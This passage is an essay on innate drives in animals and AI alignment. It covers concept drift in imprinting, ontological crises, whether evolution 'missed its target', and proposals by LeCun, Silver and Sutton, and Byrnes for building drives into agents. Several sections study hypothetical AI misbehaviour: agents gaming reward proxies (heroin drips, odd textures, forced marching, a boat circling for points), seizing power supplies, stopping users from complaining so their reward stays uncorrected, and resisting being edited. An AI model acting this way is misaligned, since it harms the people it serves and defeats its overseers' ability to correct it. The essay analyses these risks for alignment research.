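The wish for acceptance could fail at any of these points. If Byrnes is right about eye contact, a television presenter who looks into the camera should set off some of the usual reaction in viewers, although she can't see them. A flatterer instead exploits the learned model, by giving someone a false belief about what he thinks. Someone whom many people sincerely admire may still have no children, in which case only the last step has failed.

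### When the cortex stores a concept differently

In Byrnes's model of imprinting, the predictor stops learning after the critical period, but the cortex that supplies its inputs keeps learning. A reader pointed out that as the gosling learned more about the world, a different pattern of neurons might come to represent its mother, even if she never changed. The predictor would then respond to her less and less.

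We can see how this could happen by picturing each pattern of cortical activity as an arrow of length 1. The predictor has stored the arrow for the mother, and its output is the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the one for the current activity. When the gosling sees its mother, the angle is at first 0° and the output is 1. If the mother's arrow drifts by 30°, the output falls to 0.87, and it reaches 0.5 at 60° and 0 at 90°. Meanwhile, the arrow for something else, perhaps a dog, may drift towards the stored one, and the gosling will start to find the dog attractive.

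Byrnes's idea is that the predictor can correct itself by training on its own confident judgments. Whenever it is more than 95 per cent confident that it has recognised the mother, it adjusts its connections until it is fully confident. In the arrow picture, it replaces the stored arrow with the present one whenever the output exceeds 0.95, which means the angle between the two is less than about 18°. If the mother's arrow moves by 10° between sightings, the output is 0.98 each time and the predictor can keep recognising her indefinitely. But if the gosling loses her for a while and her arrow moves by 25°, the output is only 0.91, so the predictor doesn't update, and further drift will probably make the match worse.

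The rule can also shift the predictor to something else. Suppose another goose produces an arrow 16° from the stored one. The output is 0.96, so the predictor stores that goose's arrow instead. If each later replacement is another 16° away in the same direction, the output for the mother will be 0.44 after four replacements and below zero after six. Each update makes the predictor more confident, so nothing registers as a mistake.

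During the critical period, the optic tectum supplied the teaching signal, which could be 0 even when the predictor's output was high. Under the self-correcting rule, the predictor supplies its own teaching signal, which is always 1. A meaningless pattern that crosses the threshold by chance therefore gets the same reinforcement as the mother.

As the reader suggested, also learning the mother's voice and smell would make this safer. If each sense had its own predictor, any two that agreed could correct the third, unless all three drifted together. The reader also noted that parents keep loving their children as the children grow up, although the innate cues for parental love presumably favour babies. Either some process keeps the parents' predictors up to date or a different mechanism takes over.

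Byrnes thinks drift may not be much of a problem in brains. He compares it to catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of an old skill as it learns a new one, which affects artificial networks far more than brains. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how stable the inputs to any particular predictor are.

Drift should matter least for drives whose teaching signal never stops. Every meal changes the body, so a predictor of the body's response to food can relearn its inputs as the cortex changes. The predictors in Byrnes's theory of approval can likewise keep training on a person's own arousal and pleasure for life.

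### When a person learns what dogs consist of

A child who loves the family dog will eventually learn that dogs are made of cells. A biologist could fully describe the dog in terms of cells without using the word "dog", but people who learn this still love their dogs. Turner argues that genes can't contain a procedure for carrying love over to the new description, because they can't detect that somebody's ontology has grown.

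Pope doesn't think people need such a procedure. In his view, a learner develops many overlapping ontologies and uses different ones in different situations. By the time it hears about cells, the learner's values already work across many of these ontologies. People also rarely think of one another as piles of cells, because it is seldom useful.

The learning rule from the juice example shows how this could work. Suppose a girl has attached a value of 0.5 to "Rex", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.2 to "the warm thing on my bed". When she sees Rex, all three concepts are active, so she expects a reward of 1 and gets it. Then she learns to think of him as a collection of cells as well. The new concept starts with a value of 0, so the total is still 1. Because her expectation is still correct, the rule leaves the new concept's value at 0, and she goes on loving Rex while feeling nothing for cells in a dish.

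Kulveit's theory suggests another source of stability. If the girl's concept of Rex formed partly by predicting how her body responds to him, learning about cells gives her no reason to change that prediction, because the older circuits that produce the response don't depend on what she knows about biology. This explanation fits hunger very well, since no theory of nutrition will stop a fast from being unpleasant. But a new description of a thing can change the body's response to it, as Wentworth and Lorell's example of the ant larvae showed, because the thoughts that trigger a bodily signal can change even if the signal itself is fixed.

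The cryptographer Wei Dai thinks people have avoided the hardest version of the problem without solving it. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, he imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model contains everyday objects such as coins, and its goals refer to them. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes when it is given particles.

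According to Dai, people's everyday models divide the world into the self, other people and "dumb matter", and their values apply to those categories. They treat a person's pain almost as a label attached to that person, although physics contains no such label. When they learn physics, they keep the old model and add rules for using the new formulas in limited circumstances. An engineer can calculate the stresses in a bridge without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain. People have so far avoided having to translate their goals from one ontology to another, which is what de Blanc's method does.

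Dai doubts that they can skip it forever. If there were many copies of a person, or if several minds merged, the label "self" would no longer refer to one thing. A wish for Rita's respect would be hard to interpret if there were a thousand copies of Rita and half of them despised you. Dai takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, because evolution assembled people's present models piecemeal. Some readers replied that they had never faced such a crisis, and one said that learning about atoms hadn't made it hard to eat apples. That fits both accounts, since Dai and Pope both expect the concept of an apple to survive.

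Losing religious faith may be an ontological crisis that people already go through. The LessWrong entry *Ontological crisis* uses it as its clear human example, because a believer's goals can suddenly seem obsolete or even meaningless. Dai considers it mild at most, since a world with no gods still contains the self, other people and matter. But a commenter made a good case that finding that something you value doesn't exist is harder than finding that it consists of smaller parts. You can still feed and pet a dog after learning that it is made of cells, but if there is no God, nothing else can be pleased with you in God's place.

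Another commenter suggested that this might be so disorienting because someone who always puts avoiding God's displeasure first almost never decides anything by their other preferences. Once they lose their faith, those neglected preferences have to guide their whole life. Innate drives would help at this point, because hunger and the wish for company don't depend on the lost belief. One reader said he was depressed for about two weeks after concluding that life had no point. He recovered when he realised that he still cared about things, which he attributed partly to his genes.

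### Did evolution miss its target?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, disagree about what the human case shows. Like natural selection, training an AI system repeatedly favours whatever scores well, and nobody writes the resulting goals by hand. If selection for fitness produced people who don't care about fitness, training an AI to be helpful might produce one that doesn't care about helping.

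Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think evolution did miss its target in this sense. In their online supplement *A lot of people want kids*, they point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, while people compete hard for promotions and places at famous universities. Many people do want children, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these people care about genes. They imagine a treatment that prevents every illness and leaves a child's personality unchanged, but replaces all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it, even though it would end the family's genetic line.

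*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first, which Soares hopes everyone can accept, is that humans don't literally maximise genetic fitness. The second, more controversial claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be very good. Two goals that roughly agree in ordinary conditions tend to diverge when an agent pursues one of them to an extreme. Soares agrees that evolution can't really want anything, so there is no fact about whether it "wanted" descendants or copies of genes. This doesn't reassure him, because an AI might find human wishes just as ambiguous and have no reason to care about them anyway.

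Yudkowsky and Soares also think that kindness depended on accidents of human history. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model. These predictions weren't fully separate from their own feelings, so they winced when somebody else dropped a rock on a toe. This resembles Byrnes's theory, in which predictors trained on a person's own body respond to other people's feelings. An AI doesn't start with a body or brain like ours, so it would have to learn about human pain in some other way. Some of the accidents were cultural. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian beliefs about the equality of souls helped to end slavery, and they aren't sure that people would have reached the same values without those beliefs.

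Cannell thinks evolution succeeded spectacularly, judging by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1 on this measure, he estimates that humans score more than 10,000. The order of magnitude is plausible, since eight billion people would outnumber a species of 300,000 apes by about 27,000 to one. On this measure, it doesn't matter that people use condoms or rarely think about their genes. The mixture of hunger, lust, affection and family pride still spread those genes, and Cannell suspects that an ape built to think only about fitness would have done worse.

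He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of clever dinosaurs or elephants. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because there is no sign that any species other than humans reached that stage. One success is a small sample, and nobody would be here to discuss it if humans had stopped reproducing.

A critic objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not whatever increases the total number of genes. Suppose that carriers of a gene have 5 per cent more offspring than everyone else, but that as the gene spreads, it gradually reduces everybody's offspring by up to 10 per cent. The gene will still spread through the whole population. If the population was stable before, each generation will then be 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times the size of the last, so the species will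 shrink even though selection favoured the gene throughout its spread.

Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, which limits such genes. Another commenter also doubted the critic's measure, relative frequency, because a gene could get a perfect score while reducing a population from a million to ten, which doesn't seem like success. The critic answered Cannell that selection between species is far weaker than selection within them. He argued that treating a large population as the target means choosing the target after seeing the result. The critic is right about how selection mostly works, but Cannell can fairly say that human reproduction hasn't collapsed on any reasonable measure.

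Pope rejects the comparison for a different reason. Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that breaks its alignment, and he takes the rise of humans as a precedent. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. For most of history, animals learned a great deal during their lives and nearly all of it was lost when they died, while selection changed their genes only slightly. Once culture let people pass on what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate far faster than genes could change. AI training already keeps what a system learns, so Pope expects no comparable jump.

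Pope accepts that AI systems may help produce their successors' training data, much as one human generation teaches the next, but he expects a smaller effect. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that he attributes the human leap to exactly these mechanisms. Shard theory gives Pope another reason to distrust the human precedent. If people get their values from the rewards in their own lives, someone who grows up with ice cream has learned different values from different experiences, with much the same innate rewards, rather than departed from values formed on the savannah.

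The philosopher Will MacAskill adds that AI developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many unusual situations, examine its internal workings to some extent, and train against a desire for power. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that the most important situation is one in which a system really could take control, and that nobody can test this safely or fake it convincingly. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) concludes that evolution is not a great analogy for AI but remains mostly pessimistic about alignment.

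Cannell's measure is the right way to judge whether a set of proxies has kept a species going so far. Knowing what people want is more useful for predicting what they will do with new options, such as children without DNA. Cannell expects selection to correct any serious failure, because people who want children for their own sake will leave more descendants. But that correction takes many generations and depends on enough people continuing to reproduce in the ordinary way. It would not work on children who had no genes to pass on.

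## Giving innate drives to artificial agents

Engineers can't wait many generations for selection to correct a badly chosen drive. But unlike genes, they can let an agent learn about the world first and then look inside the agent for the concept they want it to care about. They can also specify a drive before any learning starts, as genes do, or tell the agent in words that it has a need.

Any of these methods might give the agent only a description of a drive. For the rats, a shortage of salt was enough to make a lever they had always avoided attractive. By the same standard, an artificial agent has a drive if the need itself changes what the agent pursues, whether or not anyone mentions the need.

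### Drives that mammals share

An early idea was to start from what people share with other mammals. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divided human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. On this view, much of what people call their values, such as customs around preparing food, comes from history, so designers wouldn't have to write it into a machine. For the mammalian part, they used Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Seeking drives a mother to find food for her young. A young animal feels panic or grief when it loses its caregiver, and this system drives animals towards one another.

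Sarma and Hay wanted an agent to learn human values by watching what people do, with the mammalian list as its starting guess. A good guess reduces the number of observations the agent needs. Suppose it is estimating the probability that a man cares about his friend, and each action it observes is three times as likely if he cares as if he doesn't. If the agent starts at 1 in 100, it needs five observations to raise the probability above one half. If it starts at 1 in 4, because most mammals that live in groups care about somebody, it needs two.

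They also hoped that many disagreements between cultures would turn out to be superficial. In their example, one friend wants Indian food because she likes spices, and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles. Once the friends explain this, they can go to a Thai restaurant, which serves both. It's harder to see a similar compromise between two people who both want to lead the same group.

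The proposal leaves unclear whether the agent should have the seven systems or only expect to find them in people. Sarma and Hay mostly describe a guess about human values, but they also imagine an AI built around a "core mammalian goal structure". The difference matters a great deal for rage, which an agent should understand but probably shouldn't have. They report no experiments, and a programmer couldn't work out what to measure from a list that includes "care" and "play".

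### A fixed cost and a learned critic

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) outlines an agent that learns a world model and uses it to plan. The part of the agent that judges situations has two components, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The intrinsic cost is fixed and computes the agent's immediate discomfort as a single number. The critic learns to predict future values of that number. The agent tries to keep its discomfort low over the long run.

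One simple way to write the cost of a plan is

J = C(s₁) + … + C(s_T) + V(s_T),

where s₁ to s_T are the states that the world model predicts, C is the intrinsic cost, and V is the critic's estimate of all the discomfort that will follow. Suppose a robot's battery is half full, and C is the fraction of the charge that is missing. If the robot stays where it is for two steps, its discomfort will be 0.5 each time. If it walks to its charger, it will use power, and its discomfort will be 0.6 and then 0.7. But the critic has learned that being far from a charger leads to about 4 units of later discomfort, while standing beside one leads to only 0.5. Staying therefore costs 5.0 in total and walking costs 1.8, so the robot walks.

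The designer needed to provide only a battery gauge, and the robot learned what a charger is and why it matters. The robot has a hunger drive by the standard above, because a falling charge changes what it does. LeCun's critic serves much the same function as the learned predictors in Byrnes's theory. The intrinsic cost can also take a predicted state as input, so the agent can find an imagined situation uncomfortable, just as the hungry person finds an imagined restaurant attractive.

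LeCun's list of possible costs also includes social ones. The agent might find human company and praise rewarding, find people's pain unpleasant, and feel good when it perceives joy nearby, though no gauge measures any of these. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) points out that LeCun's paper covers these costs in only a few phrases, and he tries to work out how someone might build them.

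As Byrnes reads it, people would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame on five questions. The designers would combine the ratings, train a network to predict the result, and fix that network permanently inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. The table shows his ratings for that scene beside invented ratings for an ordinary conversation. The total weights every question equally and subtracts the pain rating.

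| Question | Ordinary conversation | People on heroin drips |
|---|---|---|
| Am I interacting with humans? | 9 | 10 |
| Are nearby humans experiencing joy? | 6 | 10 |
| Am I in the company of humans? | 9 | 10 |
| Is a human praising me? | 3 | 10 |
| Is a human in pain? | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 40 |

Byrnes accepts that the agent might not do this, since most people know that heroin feels good and still avoid it, but he argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the agent to refrain. The fixed network has to evaluate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Because the agent searches for plans with a low cost, it will tend to find the cases that the network or the critic gets wrong. For example, an agent that enjoyed films of happy people might start editing them and discover that certain odd textures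 raise its score enormously. These textures would act like the red rod that Tinbergen made for herring gull chicks, except that the agent would make them itself.

Even a drive based on a battery gauge gives an agent a reason to prevent people from leaving it uncharged, perhaps by charming them or gaining control of the power supply. Designers could leave out hunger, but Byrnes thinks curiosity causes a similar problem and may be essential for learning. He also doubts that treating the agent well would be enough to make it kind in return. People often respond to good treatment with kindness, but they have social drives as well as hunger, and a sociopath may only pretend to be kind.

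A reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost would receive latent variables from the world model, not raw video, and that this should help because the world model has already separated people from pictures of people. Byrnes agreed that this might make one of the two problems less severe, but thought it would make the rating harder. If the agent notices someone who is physically comfortable but distressed, the right rating depends on whether the agent is thinking about the comfort or the distress, and the raters would have to work that out from its internal activity.

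He also noticed that the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed. This is the gosling's problem again, since a fixed circuit stops working when the meaning of its inputs changes. The reader suggested slowing the world model's learning, possibly so much that its high-level concepts barely changed in five years, and adding networks that translate its states into text. That might keep the social drives responding to the right things, but an agent that can hardly revise its concepts would be bad at science. The battery gauge's reading wouldn't need this protection, because its meaning doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

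### Hunger as a reward signal

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience rather than from human data. They want agents to get their rewards from measurements of the world. They call these measurements grounded signals, and their examples include hunger, profit, exam results, "likes" and energy consumption (quoted in Byrnes, 2025, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*).

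It isn't obvious whose hunger an artificial agent's drive would track. A robot could use its battery level, but a program in a data centre has no comparable signal unless its designers invent one. The signal could instead come from people reporting how hungry they are. An agent rewarded for lowering those reports would have a drive to feed people, or to persuade them to report less hunger, without being hungry itself. Its drive would depend on the state of others, as the drive of Yoshida and Man's Possessor partly depended on its partner's energy.

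Silver and Sutton don't want to reward an agent for only one signal. They suggest a network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If she wants to learn Spanish, it might depend on her exam results. She could also say how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust the combination. In its simplest form, the reward would be

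r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a signal and the user's feedback changes the weights w.

Byrnes objects that feedback can't help if every available combination of weights rewards something terrible, and calls a system with 100 adjustable weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Suppose the signals are thousands of steps and hours of sleep, both with a weight of 1. Encouraging the user to take a daily walk gives her 8,000 steps and seven hours of sleep, for a reward of 15. Forcing her to march all day gives her 30,000 steps and the same sleep, for a reward of 37. Reducing the weight on steps to 0.1 brings the rewards closer, to 7.8 and 10, but forcing her to march still earns more at any positive weight.

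Silver had already given a partial answer in a podcast. If an agent started covering the world in paperclips, he said, people would become distressed, and the system would notice and change what it was optimising. He didn't claim to have the answers and said the problem needed a great deal of research. This is a reasonable way to correct a weak agent, and engineers already do something similar. When an agent meant to race a boat drove in circles to collect points, they could change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this stops working once an agent can plan around the correction. If an agent expected the user to complain about the marching and the complaint to change its reward, it would have a reason to stop her from complaining.

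Designers could reward only what happens in the next hour, which would give the agent less reason to make elaborate plans against its user. Byrnes accepts that this might help, but it would also remove the agent's ability to pursue long-term goals, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

A further objection is that an agent can learn what earns social acceptance without wanting it. Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for a few minutes and then get an ice cream. You learn that queuing leads to ice cream, so you will want to queue if you like ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to do what others do, particularly people they admire, but that depends on a social drive. An agent without one could learn everything about Ahmed's opinion of queue-jumpers and be no more inclined to wait its turn. Similarly, an agent rewarded for profit or exam results could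 learn exactly when Rita despises it, yet have no reason to mind unless her contempt affected those rewards.

Some readers disagreed with Byrnes about what a rewarded agent would want. One argued that an agent rewarded when somebody presses a button will care at first about the button, then about the wire behind it as the agent gets smarter, and finally about the reward itself. Byrnes replied that an agent judges a plan by the values it has now. If it has learned to value a pressed button and has never tampered with the wire, tampering may seem bad to it, just as taking an addictive drug seems bad to someone who understands how the drug works but has never tried it. This is a good answer as long as the agent never tampers with the wire, because doing so even once could change its values. The answer also implies that designers can't predict from the reward alone what an agent will want.

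### Choosing a concept after it has been learned

In Turner's example, an engineer who wanted an AI to value trees had to write its utility function before training, but a real engineer could wait. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, Byrnes (2023) proposes letting an agent learn about the world, finding its concept of human flourishing, and then editing the agent to value that concept very highly. He expects the agent to have the concept by then because it has to understand what people mean by the words. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Herd (2024) generalizes this approach by letting a system learn all kinds of representations, using any method, and then selecting its goals from among them.

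Byrnes explains the idea with a person who suddenly loves the moon because somebody she idolises says it is wonderful. He assumes that the brain values a thought by averaging the values of its parts. Suppose the thought of a moon poster has three equally weighted parts, "the moon", "a poster on the wall" and "a white circle on black", with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The thought is worth 0.1. If the moon's value rises to 0.9, the thought is worth 0.4, and she may buy the poster. Trips to the moon also become more attractive to her, and a plan to blow it up becomes horrifying, although nobody has taught her these reactions separately.

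The designer only needs a way to find flourishing among the agent's own concepts, not a physical definition of it or a sensor for it. Byrnes suggests showing the agent videos and recording which of its neurons become active when someone says "human flourishing". He acknowledges that those neurons might represent a person saying the words, in which case the agent could end up wanting people to repeat the phrase. Engineers would have to check when the neurons were active and what they were connected to.

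Some concepts would be much harder to find this way. To locate the agent's concept of itself being sincerely helpful, engineers would have to observe it while it was being sincerely helpful, but an agent that was only pretending would look the same from outside. The concept of being accepted by others poses a milder version of this problem. Videos show many people winning and losing respect, but an agent's wish for acceptance concerns other people's respect for the agent itself.

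If the edit works, the agent should have a real drive, because the new value affects every plan that involves the concept. The agent also has less reason to deceive itself. Byrnes points out that someone who loves the moon wouldn't make herself believe that a paper circle on her ceiling was the moon, because that would be a bad plan by her present values. For the same reason, people refuse a drug that would make them feel respected.

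The agent still has to do ordinary things such as recharging its battery. If it valued only human flourishing, it would have to work out every time how charging its battery served that goal. Byrnes would therefore let value spread to whatever helps, as it spreads from food to the money that buys it. But the agent would then value a charged battery to some extent for its own sake, and might eventually decide that it cared more about charged batteries than about human flourishing. He hopes that human flourishing will keep the highest value, since the value that spreads should be weaker than its source.

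Timing is another difficulty, because the agent must understand flourishing before the edit but not yet be able to resist being edited. Byrnes also has no method for when the concept breaks up as the agent learns more. The agent might decide, for instance, that people who had radically altered their own bodies no longer counted as human. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

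Language models arrange emotion concepts much as people do, which suggests that engineers could find at least some concepts in a learned model. One reader of *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* expected that a system could learn abstract concepts such as human flourishing fairly easily, even from text alone.

Finding a concept doesn't show that anyone can attach motivation to it, though. Making a person's concept of the moon more active would make her think about the moon, whereas raising the concept's value would make her like thoughts that involve it. Byrnes's plan requires raising the value, and he assumes that the agent's world model and value function are separate, so that engineers know where to make the change. A reader commenting on his essay on LeCun doubted that the separation would be so clean, because the parts of the agent that choose and evaluate actions would probably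 develop small world models of their own. A language model that only predicts text has no separate value function. Strengthening its representation of hunger might make it write more about food without giving it any lasting motivation to get some.

### Building a wish for approval

Animals seem to combine the two methods, since fixed circuits give value to learned concepts. According to the Asterisk essay, some of the most useful ideas for AI alignment will come from studying how the brain's steering system trains its learner. Byrnes (2026) tries to apply this approach to social drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He would give an agent the sympathy and approval rewards from his theory of the human brain and leave out the two rewards that concern enemies.

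He wants both because sympathy alone could again lead to the heroin drips. An agent that only wanted people to feel pleasure might decide that continuous bliss was the best future, whatever people thought of it. Approval reward should make the agent care about norms and about what people want for themselves.

To produce these rewards, fixed code has to be able to read the agent's concepts of human feelings. Byrnes considers three ways to arrange this:

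- The agent could have feelings of its own, and learned predictors could use them to find the concepts, as he thinks happens in people.
- Programmers could let the agent watch people and then look for the concepts themselves.
- Programmers could write the concepts by hand.

He leans towards having programmers look for them. Writing them by hand seems nearly impossible to him, because most of the work is connecting a concept such as embarrassment to everything else the agent knows. All three would benefit from a complete account of how human emotions work, which nobody has.

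Other parts would be easier to build than they were to evolve. Programmers can already train good detectors for faces and speech, so they could direct the agent's social attention to people rather than teddy bears. They could also choose whose approval mattered to the agent, a choice that Byrnes notes parents cannot make for their teenagers.

The agent might still learn to want the wrong thing. People would sometimes approve of it when it hadn't been honest, so it would learn more easily to seem honest than to be honest, as the child in the earlier example learned to value smiles over regard. A very powerful agent might even alter people's brains to make them admire it more. Byrnes counters that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't manipulate. A person who takes pride in honesty may stay honest even when nobody could find out.

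To get that kind of pride, Byrnes suggests giving the agent a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He thinks people come to admire others who share their enthusiasms. For example, a man who loves the taste of wine will tend to admire wine experts, then feel proud when he becomes one. An agent that loved understanding might likewise admire people who share what they know, and want to be like them. Byrnes admits that this route to honesty is convoluted and that he isn't sure how part of it works in people. The proposal also depends on his theory of the human circuit, which nobody has tested directly.

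Drift would also be a problem for the labels for feelings. If programmers keep training the labels, the agent may eventually find situations in which the labels reward something nobody intended. If programmers stop, the labels may lose their meaning as the agent's concepts change. Byrnes considers both options unacceptable and hasn't found an alternative.

### Needs described in words

A designer can also give a language-model agent a need by describing it in the text the model reads. The text might say that the agent's energy is 3 out of 10, that a meal adds 2 and that each hour takes away 1. A separate program tracks the energy level, and the model decides what to do next. This is the easiest method, because the designer can use everyday words. She could also write that the agent wants its neighbours' respect, and a model that has read thousands of stories about insults would probably recognise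 Rita's remark as an insult.

Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that such an agent has a drive. In its main training, a language model learns to write whatever came next in human-written text. It therefore turns what it has observed directly into behaviour, whereas a person who sees somebody eating doesn't start to chew. A model at this stage doesn't need to want anything in order to imitate, unlike people, who imitate others when they want to. If the text says that a character is hungry, the model will tend to write that he looks for food, because that is what hungry characters do.

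The behaviour can still be reliable. Byrnes thinks kindness in the language models of 2025 was some evidence that they were not secretly callous, because they got most of their habits from people. He expects this evidence to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. A model that plays a hungry character may also look for food quite consistently. But it would be copying people's descriptions of hunger, and the models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested mentioned internal states less often than people do. Its imitation may be least accurate in the respects that depend on having a body.

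To test whether the need or its description caused the behavior, researchers could keep counting the agent's energy but remove every mention of it from the text. A robot with LeCun's intrinsic cost would still go to its charger. A language model that doesn't learn during the test would have no information about its energy, so it would probably eat only when a meal seemed to fit the story. If developers had instead trained the model with rewards for keeping its energy up, and let it read a gauge, it might look for food without any story about hunger. It would then have acquired the drive in much the same way as the robot.

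Another test would change only the name of the quantity. Researchers could tell one agent that its energy should stay near 100, and tell another the same about its "glim", a made-up quantity. Each would start at 60 and could collect items worth 20. An agent keeping a quantity in balance should collect two items and stop, whatever the quantity was called. If the first agent stopped at 100 and the second went on collecting, the first agent's restraint would have come from what people have written about being full. Respect is harder to test this way, because someone would first have to decide how many points Rita's remark should take away.
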